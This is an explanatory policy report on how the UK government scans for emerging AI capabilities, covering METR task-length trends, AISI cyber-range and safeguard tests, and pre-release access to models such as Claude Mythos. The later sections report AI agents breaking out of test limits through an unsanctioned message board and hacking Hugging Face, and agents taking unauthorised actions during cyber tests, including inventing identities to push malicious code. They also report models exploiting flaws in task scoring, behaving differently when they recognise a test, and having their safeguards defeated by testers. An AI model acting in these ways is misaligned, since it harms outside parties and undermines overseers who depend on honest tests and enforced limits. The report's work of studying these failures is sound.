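# How governments scan the horizon for new AI capabilities, and who should take part

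## What horizon scanning is and why AI makes it hard

Horizon scanning is the systematic search for early signs of developments that could matter to policy. Governments use it to watch for animal diseases, invasive species and new technologies, and in 2023 the UK government gave it a formal place in its plans for artificial intelligence (AI). Scanners try to learn of a change while ministers and officials still have useful choices about it, but they do not claim to know what will happen.

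Scanners look for weak signals, which are early, ambiguous signs of a change that may become important. A job advert or an odd result in a conference paper can be one. According to the Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight*, a weak signal often starts as background noise and becomes part of a pattern only when someone connects it with other information. In AI, governments worry most about signals related to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The few companies that train these models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, are called frontier developers.

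### Scanning and its neighbours

Horizon scanning is one method of organised thinking about the future. Officials often use the term for all such methods, but "foresight" is the better word for the whole group. The example of an AI system that carries out AI research from start to finish with no human directing it helps to distinguish these methods.

A horizon scanner collects hints that such a system is getting closer, for instance a paper in which an AI model designed and ran a useful experiment by itself. A forecaster estimates the probability of a precisely stated event, such as "by the end of 2028 a frontier developer will release a model that no human researcher helped to design". Once the date arrives, anyone can check whether it happened. A scenario writer supposes that the event has happened, without giving it a probability, and coherently describes the world around it so that officials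 can see whether their plans would still work. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), for example, includes one future in which AI progress "takes off".

A risk register lists risks, with scores for each one's likelihood and harm and the name of the person responsible for it. Autonomous AI research would be one entry. Intelligence warning comes closest to scanning. Warning analysts start from a threat that somebody has already identified and watch for warning indicators, which are observable events that they chose in advance because each would suggest that the threat is near. For autonomous AI research, an indicator might be a developer giving most of its computing power to experiments that no employee had proposed.

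In practice, scanning and warning overlap. Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland, in *Scanning horizons in research, policy and practice*, distinguish exploratory scanning, which searches widely for issues nobody has listed yet, from issue-centred scanning, which looks for further signals that confirm or undercut an issue already on the list. A government watching AI needs both. Exploratory scanning is probably harder to defend when budgets are set, because nobody can say beforehand what it will find.

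### Collect, judge, pass on

Manuals divide the work differently. UN Global Pulse's *A Horizon Scan User Manual* (2023) has five steps, from framing the exercise to reporting the results. The Government Office for Science's *The Futures Toolkit* also has five, but they begin with recruiting a group of scanners and picking the sources to search. Both processes involve three basic jobs: collecting evidence, judging it, and passing it to someone who can act.

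Conservation scientists run a well-documented annual scan that shows the first two jobs clearly. Wintle and colleagues describe how about 25 experts spend several months searching papers, reports, websites and conferences. Each expert then anonymously submits short summaries of two to five issues that seem new, plausible and potentially important, and everyone scores all the issues. The organisers keep roughly twice as many as they will publish. They give each participant about five to investigate, usually outside that person's own speciality, in the hope that a non-specialist will have fewer preconceptions. The group then meets to debate the shortlist and score it again, and the top 15 issues appear in a journal. Structured procedures like this one, for collecting and combining experts' judgements, are a form of expert elicitation.

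Civil servants do a smaller version of the same thing when they fill in the Government Office for Science's one-page template, *Horizon Scanning* (2024). They score the scale of a signal's impact and the certainty of the outcome from 1 to 5, then guess when the impact would come.

The third job, deciding what to act on, is the weak one. It typically happens after a scan has finished, and Wintle and colleagues note that it can be unclear who is responsible for carrying the results into policy. They think the results may be more likely to be neglected when no policymaker asked for the scan. The *Futures Toolkit* advises planning, before scanning starts, how the findings will feed into a particular policy or strategy. People have not done this for much of the history of the UK's own horizon scanning.

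### Who scans for the UK government

The Government Office for Science, under the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, Dame Angela McLean, advises the Prime Minister and Cabinet. According to the office's *Futures, Foresight and Emerging Technologies*, its staff run a technology scanning service, train civil servants and convene networks of officials doing similar work. They are also building a web application to give officials access to the office's data on new technologies. Many departments have their own scanning teams. The environment department, for example, hired a contractor in 2024–25 to help build up its capability, according to the office's *Weak signals and trend analysis* (2025). The Cabinet Office, which coordinates government, has a separate foresight team for issues that cut across departments.

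When a signal looks serious, the science office can follow it with a rapid technology assessment, a short review of the evidence and expert opinion. *Scanning the horizon for the next technology surprise* (2025), a guest article by the office's staff for the trade association techUK, describes the system. It defines a technology surprise as a disruptive and unexpected development in science or technology, and gives as its example the public release of ChatGPT in late 2022, which set off much of today's AI policy. The "numerous and clear" signals it then describes, about AI in robotics, date from after that release.

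### A short history of a recurring problem

In 2010 the government scrapped a Cabinet Office horizon scanning team that concentrated on security. Ross (2013), in *Civil servants have built a telescope*, called this a "remarkable lack of foresight". Two years later the Cabinet Secretary, Sir Jeremy Heywood, the UK's most senior civil servant, asked Jon Day to look at what remained. Day chaired the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses the intelligence agencies' reports for ministers. Day was a logical choice. One witness later told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that people who do the scanning are "least able to judge" whether it is going in the right direction, and compared them to an intelligence agency whose reports go before Day's committee.

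Day submitted the Cabinet Office's *Review of Cross-Government Horizon Scanning* (2012) at the end of that year. The government declassified it in January 2013 and accepted every recommendation, according to Chambers (2013), in *New structure to help plan for long term*. Day found that about twenty departments and agencies scanned regularly, but that government made little use of their work. Analysts often set their own tasks, with only a vague idea of the decision their work might inform. Their papers were long and poorly presented, and seldom explained what the findings meant for policy. Senior people had trouble finding time for issues that might not have an effect for up to 50 years, if ever. Practitioners used "horizon scanning" to mean one technique, while their customers used it to mean all analysis of the future.

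So Day defined horizon scanning as a systematic examination of information to identify threats, risks, emerging issues and opportunities "beyond the Parliamentary term", so that policymakers can prepare. The government still uses this definition. Day also proposed that the Cabinet Secretary take responsibility for horizon scanning and meet a small group of departmental heads three times a year to discuss it. Below them, a group of directors would commission work and filter the results every quarter. A secretariat of three or four people would support everyone.

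Parliament's Science and Technology Committee held an inquiry into how well the government had carried out the review. Its chair, Andrew Miller, criticised the programme in UK Parliament's *Flawed 'horizon scanning' programme an 'echo chamber' for Government views* (2014). The new bodies consisted entirely of civil servants, the programme had no web page of its own, and the existing experts in the Government Office for Science played only a marginal part. The criticism is stronger because Day's text had recommended appointing a non-executive director to bring in outside views and involving academics in the analysis. The structure lacked breadth, meaning a range of disciplines, countries, sectors and affected groups among the people who advise.

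The committee wanted the science office moved into the Cabinet Office, closer to power. Officials had said in the Cabinet Office's *Horizon Scanning* (2014) that they welcomed challenge, but the government saw no "compelling reasons" for the move. That November, Research Professional News reported that Miller had accused the government of "serious weakness" in its reply. Civil Service Quarterly's *Horizon scanning* (2016) described the central team as a partnership between the two offices, with the Cabinet Secretary ultimately responsible.

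AI renewed interest in horizon scanning. In a March 2023 white paper, the UK government proposed leaving AI regulation to existing regulators and supporting them with a few central functions, including horizon scanning. The scanners would monitor trends and opportunities in AI, help a separate risk team spot new risks for a society-wide risk register, and bring together "industry, frontier researchers, academia and other key stakeholders". A frontier researcher is a scientist or engineer with recent hands-on experience of building or testing frontier AI, at a frontier developer or elsewhere.

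That list of participants mixes two kinds of adviser. Members of an expert group are chosen for what they know, while members of a stakeholder forum speak for interests or sectors. An official needs experts to learn what a new model can do, but may need stakeholders to learn whom it will affect. The white paper's scanning function had to serve both purposes. The UK government soon added technical expertise. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, its response to the consultation on the white paper, describes bringing experts together in an AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. The institute's work includes pre-release testing, in which an outside body evaluates a model before the developer releases it.

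### What is different about AI

Day's definition puts the horizon beyond the parliamentary term, which in the UK lasts up to five years, and that is far too distant for AI. The Government Office for Science cites measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, of the longest software tasks that frontier models can finish alone about half the time. The figure rose 180-fold in under two years, from around 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. A scanner who looked only past the next election would have missed this rise. The measurements cover only software tasks, and half the attempts fail, so the numbers do not carry over to every kind of work.

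Speed matters more because developers do not specify a new model's abilities in advance, as engineers do with an aircraft. A model learns from examples, and its training may reward it for something as narrow as predicting the next word in a text. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science by more than 100 experts, write that developers cannot always predict which behaviours will emerge when they train a new model. Developers can also make an existing model more capable by refining it after its initial training or by letting it use more computing power on each answer. A scanner therefore cannot work out a model's abilities from its design, and an assessment can go out of date without a new model appearing. Automated searches can miss new abilities because they depend on the right keywords, as Wintle and colleagues point out, and nobody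 has a keyword for an ability that no one has noticed.

AI performance is also uneven, or "jagged", as Bengio and colleagues call it. In February 2026, leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but still made mistakes when counting the objects in a picture. Most people judge competence by assuming that someone who can do a hard task can probably do easier ones, which is decent evidence about a person but fails in both directions for AI. An official who sees a model fail at something simple may wrongly dismiss a report that it has done something difficult, and an excellent test result may be weak evidence that the model can do a whole job.

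A few companies hold much of the best evidence. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so outside scientists cannot simply repeat the work. Developers keep much of what they know about training data and internal tests private, sometimes for good commercial or security reasons, and Bengio and colleagues add that the leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. Scanners who read only public information are therefore studying older, less capable models. The people who could correct them mostly work for frontier developers, and so have a conflict of interest, meaning a tie, such as pay or shares, that could bias an adviser's judgement or reasonably appear to.

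Even with a good early warning, governments respond slowly. The best models improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years. The science office's first set of AI scenarios, written in 2023, came out in April 2025. Rules can also become outdated. Some governments decided which models need extra scrutiny by how much computing power goes into training them. Developers then found large gains from using more computing power while the model is answering, which a threshold based only on training may miss.

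### The evidence dilemma

AI capabilities advance faster than evidence about them accumulates, which creates what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early, on thin evidence, may impose measures that are ineffective or harmful, and these may be hard to remove. If it waits for conclusive evidence, AI may cause harm first.

The dilemma is serious for horizon scanning because weak signals are, by definition, poor evidence, so a department that insists on proof will discard what its scanners find. Wintle and colleagues cite an older argument by Schultz that scanning and evidence-based policy contradict each other, since scanners look for issues that a definitive body of evidence may not yet support.

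In 2023 the UK government leaned towards waiting before regulating AI. Its white paper cited a review by Sir Patrick Vallance, which had warned that rushing to regulate too early could stifle innovation, and said that ministers needed stronger evidence before deciding on new laws. That position is defensible, but only if somebody will notice in time that the wait should end. The white paper gave that task to the central functions, including horizon scanning.

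Which mistake is worse depends a good deal on how hard it is to undo. Parliament can amend a badly chosen threshold, though slowly, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published for anyone to download. The case for acting on incomplete evidence is therefore stronger when the harm would be severe and permanent. Several developers reasoned roughly this way in 2025, when their tests could not rule out that new models would give novices meaningful help in making biological weapons. They added safeguards to the models at release without waiting for proof that the danger was real.

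Governments also have options between regulating and waiting. They can require measures that mainly produce evidence, such as safety tests, public disclosures by developers, whistleblower protection and incident reports. China, the European Union and the United States have begun to introduce such measures. Bengio and colleagues expect them to give policymakers more relevant information, but in early 2026 they were too new to know how useful they would be.

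## Public evidence and government tests as warning signs

A government can learn a good deal about AI before asking companies for confidential information. Its analysts can read research papers and benchmark results, which are scores on standard sets of tasks. They can follow spending on chips and data centres, download open-weight models, and record incidents in which AI causes harm. They can also pay for access to released models, as any customer can, and test them.

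### The 2021 proposal and what followed

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone, then a Cambridge researcher, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that traditional policymaking was struggling to keep pace with AI, and that governments should pay for a permanent capacity to measure it systematically. Officials would watch AI systems already in use for signs of harm, and AI research for signs of new capabilities. Whittlestone and Clark suggested starting with small pilot projects, such as competitions to measure progress in an area that matters to policy.

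Much of the capability tracking is already in place. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier models since November 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on work with more than 30 of them. METR, a non-profit, publishes its measurements of public models, and the Government Office for Science cites its task-length figures. In the US, the Department of Energy has a testing tool called Stormbreaker, meant for users such as utilities and grid operators.

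Monitoring of AI in use is patchier, though AISI has shown that public data alone can reveal some trends. Its researchers searched online directories of connectors, programs that let an AI model operate external tools, and classified more than 1,000 for finance. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new finance connectors let a model take actions such as transferring assets, rather than only read and analyse data. The researchers could not tell from the listings whether the connectors did what their publishers claimed.

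### What outsiders can see, and when

Research papers are the most informative public signal because researchers explain in them how they got their results. But papers come out only after the work is done, and developers choose what to publish. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR released a study in November 2026 suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Few findings could matter more to anyone scanning for signs of autonomous AI research, but the published study was heavily redacted, so outsiders could not properly check it.

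Spending is the earliest warning sign, since companies must order chips and build data centres before they can train models on them. The Government Office for Science reports that capital spending by the largest technology firms more than doubled between 2023 and 2025. Horizon scanners can infer that the companies expect more capable models, but not what those models will be able to do. Spending can also be a poor guide to who will build them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a system it had trained for a fraction of what its Western competitors spent.

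More computing power does not explain every gain in ability. AISI measured how far conversations with AI models shifted people's political views. It found that larger models were more persuasive, but that extra training aimed at persuasion had a bigger effect than size. Small open-source models that received this training could rival much larger ones. A government that watched only the biggest training runs would have missed these small models.

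Open-weight releases are useful because anyone can test them, including with the safeguards removed, as a criminal might use them. But they trail the frontier. Using outside data, AISI put the general gap between closed and open-source models at four to eight months in 2025. The lower figure comes from an index of popular benchmarks, and the higher figure is an upper bound from METR's longer tasks. AISI suspects the two differ because developers behind the frontier may tune their models for the popular benchmarks, or because open models are worse at long tasks. On cyber tasks, AISI has since found a narrower gap than the six to ten months it measured in 2025, but it does not know whether open models will match the latest jumps at the frontier.

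That lag makes open models a bad guide to what the leading companies can do today. It also means that when a closed model first shows a dangerous ability, officials can guess that they have some months before anyone can download something similar. AISI calls a period like this an "adaptation buffer", in which defenders can prepare.

Incidents provide a kind of evidence that capability tests are not designed to find. When the companion chatbot service CharacterAI went down, AISI's researchers counted more than 30 times the usual number of posts per hour in an online community of its users. Many posters described symptoms of withdrawal, such as anxiety and restlessness. This was useful evidence of emotional dependence, although people who post about a chatbot are unlikely to be typical users.

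Incidents give late warning, because at least some of the harm has already happened and someone still has to notice the incident, connect it to AI and report it. Raw counts are also hard to interpret. ChatGPT grew from roughly 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to around 800 million in late 2025, so the number of incidents could have quadrupled without the technology becoming any more dangerous.

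### The Frontier AI Trends Report

Government testing fills some of these gaps. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* combines two years of AISI test results on models released between 2022 and October 2025. The tests covered cyber security, chemistry and biology, autonomous work, abilities that might help a model escape human control, the strength of safeguards, and effects on society. Some were question sets that a computer can mark. In others, models wrote laboratory instructions or worked through a simulated computer network, experts tried to defeat safeguards, or volunteers attempted a task with and without AI. For most tests, AISI ran each task ten times per model and plotted the best result so far.

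| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | under 5% success, late 2023 | over 40%, mid-2025 |
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks | under 9% success, late 2023 | 50%, 2025 |
| Simplified self-replication tasks | under 5% success, early 2023 | over 60%, summer 2025 |
| Open-ended biology questions | about 40% below PhD-level experts, 2022 | about 60% above them, 2025 |

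AISI also estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long an expert would need, was doubling roughly every eight months. It called eight months an upper bound, so the true pace may have been faster.

The studies with people may be the most valuable to policymakers, because they measure how much a model adds to what someone could already do. AISI asked non-experts to write a protocol for recovering a virus. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI also looked for warning signs by attacking models' safeguards. Its testers needed ten minutes to get past one model's protections against biological misuse and over seven hours for a model released six months later, but they found a way around the safeguards of every system they tried.

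AISI named no models or companies and withheld the details of its most sensitive tests. It also warned against reading the results as a forecast. AISI found that models still struggled with cyberattacks that required success at several stages in a row, but this stopped being true of the best models within about six months of the October 2025 cut-off.

### The 2026 cyber results

AISI tests how well models carry out multi-stage attacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's weakly defended network. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

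AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish AISI's simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The simulation had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, vulnerable networks once someone had given it access.

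OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish the range, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A newer version of Mythos Preview then finished it in six of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, an article on the news site Yellow. The same newer version also completed an industrial control range that no earlier model had completed. The Decoder reports that AISI believed models were increasingly gaining these skills as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. If so, a scanner who watches for companies training models to hack will miss skills gained this way.

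AISI then built harder ranges. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's authority on cyber defence, reviewed the design. Zero Energy had stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and AISI had not planted a way in.

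On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models had beaten the Zero Energy range in every run they completed, 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The median cost fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and the median time fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

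Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards for the test, that no security team was watching, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The lack of safeguards matters least for horizon scanning, because officials want to know what a model can do if its safeguards fail, and AISI has found that determined experts can usually make them fail. The missing defenders and the setup error are better reasons for caution about the result, because both made the attack easier.

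Another tester's results also suggest that many targets remain out of reach. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes trials against real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, up from 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top "Elite" category.

The two AISI ranges worked very differently as warnings. On The Last Ones, a scanner could see models completing more of the 32 steps before any of them finished. On Zero Energy, the success rate went from zero to 100% between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, so anyone who recorded only passes and failures had no warning. Partial scores are probably more useful to a warning system than the headline result.

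AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release. The timing was good, but it depended on the kind of arrangement with developers that the next section covers, not just on public access. The public learned the result about two weeks after the launch.

### A worked example: the length of tasks

METR's task-length figures are the best-known measure of how fast AI is improving, and they show how much a scanner's conclusions can depend on a simple calculation. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. For most tasks, METR pays skilled people to attempt them and records how long the successful ones take. It then has an AI model try each task six times and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the time a person needs, the curve has the form

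probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the probability is one half, and *h* is the model's "50% time horizon". It is a measure of difficulty and does not say how long a model can work by itself.

The Government Office for Science's figures rose 180-fold, from 4 minutes to 12 hours, in the 23 months to February 2026. That is about 7.5 doublings, or one roughly every three months. At that rate, a department that scanned once a year could miss a fifteenfold change between scans.

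A calculation from two points ignores every model in between, and other estimates are slower.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Two points, March 2024 to February 2026 | 3.1 months | 15-fold |
| Latest reported pace, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |
| METR's fit to models since 2023 | 4.3 months | 7-fold |
| METR's fit to models since 2019 | 6.5 months | 3.6-fold |
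| AISI's cyber tasks | 8 months at most | at least 2.8-fold |

The two fitted trends come from an update by METR (2026) that January, which gives doubling times of 130.8 and 196.5 days. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a later fit of 129 days for the period since 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. The two-point figure implies a doubling time of about 93 days, which is below that interval. The November figure comes from The Information, as cited in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which adds that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

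The February endpoint is especially uncertain. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives its 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra explains that the test set contains few very long tasks and that METR more often has to estimate how long they take humans. If the starting figure is right, those limits imply yearly growth of between tenfold and about 37-fold.

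A different problem with the starting point is that it falls in a range where progress is easier. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Among tasks that took people between about 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for AI, so a rise from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nearly three of the 7.5 doublings in the UK example fall within that easier range.

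The trend is more robust than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, tried several ways of handling uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Governments may most safely use these numbers to decide how often to scan. On every estimate in the table, no more than about one doubling would occur between quarterly scans.

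METR's measure leaves out a lot of what people do at work. Its tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cyber security. They are self-contained, with success criteria that a computer can check. The people whose completion times are used for comparison know as little about the background as a new hire would. AI does worse on messier tasks. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, for instance, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America.

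Naam (2026) takes this criticism further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, comparing benchmark-based estimates of task length with OpenAI's and Google's data on real work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The ratios are rough because Naam converted scores on a different index to METR's scale, but even a much smaller gap would matter to a department planning for job losses.

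Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs first scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours, because the model had exploited a flaw in the task or its scoring.

Published results also lag behind new models. METR usually takes at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model, and it does not evaluate every model. After its May 2026 update, it still listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a published horizon. Those who use the results add further delay. The UK scenarios came out on 15 June, when the February figure was already about four months old.

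### What tests miss

A benchmark is saturated when the best models do so well that their scores no longer show which is better. In May, only three months after the 12-hour result, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next major update, reported in November that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. It added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

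AISI has the same difficulty. No model could complete its expert-level cyber challenges before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them. If a government wants its tests to keep providing warning, it has to start building the next test before models pass the current one. Stormbreaker partly addresses this because it can make a scenario steadily harder until the model fails, so users can find the limit of a model's ability without having to guess it in advance.

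Testers can also fail to bring out abilities that a model already has, which researchers call under-elicitation. Results depend heavily on the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and helps it work in steps. AISI spent two weeks improving a scaffold and raised the same model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points. Its best scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the text budget that an unoptimised one needed. Results also depend on how much testers spend, as Mythos Preview was still improving on AISI's ranges when it reached the spending limit for each run.

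AISI admits that it does not always build a special scaffold or use as much computing power as it could, and that it often cannot retrain a model for a task. A determined attacker might do all three. A model may therefore fail a test only because the testers did not find the right setup, although a pass is good evidence that it can do the task under the test conditions. Models can also sometimes recognise a test and behave differently, so test results may not match their behaviour in ordinary use.

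## Information that only AI developers hold

AISI could test GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch only because OpenAI supplied the model. By the time a developer supplies a model for testing, its own staff have usually had non-public information for weeks.

### What a developer sees first

A developer's head start begins before training, when managers decide how much computing power to use and which abilities to train for. During training, staff can watch an ability appear by testing snapshots, which are copies of the unfinished model. They can also test a version without safeguards. Anthropic describes both practices in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its public account of the model's tests and risks.

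Employees then use the model for real work, which can reveal things that short tests miss. Anthropic worried that Mythos Preview might damage its internal systems, so it reviewed the model's behaviour for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most concerning behaviour emerged only afterwards, during monitored internal use.

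Developers also know about their own failed safety tests. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents got past the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. That September, Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons committee on science and technology, asked the AI minister what reporting requirements existed for such incidents (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). This incident had an outside victim, but if an agent escapes a test and stays on its developer's own computers, nobody outside is likely to notice.

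Even so, developers do not fully understand their own models. Anthropic admitted that, late in testing Mythos Preview, it had discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model. The model had also saturated many of the objective tests, so the company relied more on noisy trends and its staff's impressions. A government with access to everything Anthropic had would still have had uncertain evidence.

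### Claude Mythos Preview, February to September 2026

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February. The company found that the model could, without human help, discover and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers. Signs of very strong general abilities had already appeared during training.

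Anthropic decided not to put the model on general sale because of the cyber results. On 7 April it announced Project Glasswing, which let a limited group use Mythos Preview for cyber defence. The group consisted of 11 large organisations, such as Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and about 40 others that run or maintain critical infrastructure.

US officials were the first to hear about Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic briefed the Commerce Department, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and other senior federal officials before announcing it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, received access to the model. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who had argued in 2021 that governments should monitor AI, confirmed the briefing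 in Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026), saying "The government has to know about this stuff."

CISA, which defends civilian federal networks, did not get full access to Anthropic's model until around June, according to Defense One (2026). Even then, the White House had not given the agency clear guidance on using it. In late April, the White House had opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access from about 50 organisations to 120. Officials feared misuse and thought Anthropic had too little computing power to serve more customers without slowing the government's own use.

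The UK's AISI was one of the first bodies outside the US to test the model, and it published results in April. The EU waited longer. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that Anthropic declined to discuss the model's cyber risks with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation had come at short notice. By 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) had reported that ENISA would join Project Glasswing. A US export restriction and long talks about the terms then delayed access. ENISA started testing about three months later, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. It tested the successor, Mythos 5, but by then Anthropic had a newer version, 5.1, which ENISA did not receive.

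Anthropic had known about the model since at least 24 February, six weeks before the public learned of it on 7 April. Its lead in hands-on access was roughly three months or more over CISA and more than six months over ENISA. These figures come from a single model that Anthropic treated unusually, so they don't show the average lead.

Six weeks matters little if progress is smooth, because on METR's trend since 2023, the length of the tasks a model can complete grows by only about 25% in that time. It matters more when a model jumps ahead of the trend, as Anthropic says Mythos Preview did.

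A government without access also had no good way to tell whether the alarm was justified. The security expert Bruce Schneier called the launch "very much a PR play", but added that the people panicking about its implications were right. Stanislav Fort, who founded the security company AISLE, showed that eight much smaller models could detect one of the bugs Anthropic had presented as a frontier discovery. But Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had also exploited the bug and documented it by itself. AISI could add independent evidence because it had access to the model.

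### Testing by invitation

The UK gets models before release when a developer chooses to share them. No law sets a deadline, and AISI cannot insist. When the arrangement works, the access can be extensive. In September 2025 Anthropic said that government researchers had received models at several stages of development, non-public configurations, and internal security information. Their findings led it to change its safeguards. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, points out that a later review can still find problems, but too late for the developer to fix them before launch.

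The arrangement nearly broke down a year later, when Anthropic did not let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release. The refusal was hard to explain, because Anthropic had let AISI test Mythos 5, which it otherwise restricted to selected US organisations. Problems in AISI's earlier cyber tests may have been a factor. Ticong reports that agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of the 122 runs, and that 17 of those actions involved Mythos 5. In one case, an agent invented identities to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations afterwards, but neither Anthropic nor AISI has confirmed that this was why AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1.

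Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that AISI would not get either company's new models. The US government seems to have been part of the obstacle. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cites press reports that the White House had blocked British officials from testing advanced US models and then reversed its decision. On 12 October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, after work with developers and the US government. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes AISI as relying on the companies' goodwill, and the autumn's events suggest that it needs the White House's as well.

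### The US framework and the June withdrawal

The US had a reporting requirement for advanced models under President Biden, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. On 2 June 2026, two months after the Mythos announcement, Trump signed an order for a voluntary replacement.

*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) tells agencies to build a classified set of tests for cyber abilities. The NSA director uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the federal government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". This period ends when those partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does, although PPC Land describes it as ending at public release.

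If this framework had existed in the spring and Anthropic had allowed the full 30 days, federal testers would have received Mythos Preview on 8 March, 12 days after Anthropic's staff. That would have been an improvement for agencies such as CISA. However, a developer can decline to take part or offer fewer days. The threshold also depends only on cyber ability, so a model that was dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology would not qualify. The order makes no commitments to other governments.

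It also says that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department imposed export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, on Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has more restrictions. The ban applied to all foreign nationals, including those living in the US and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees (Fortune, 2026). According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), Anthropic could be sure of complying only by cutting off every customer. The department relaxed the controls on 30 June. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that Fable 5 then returned worldwide, while Mythos 5 went only to approved US organisations.

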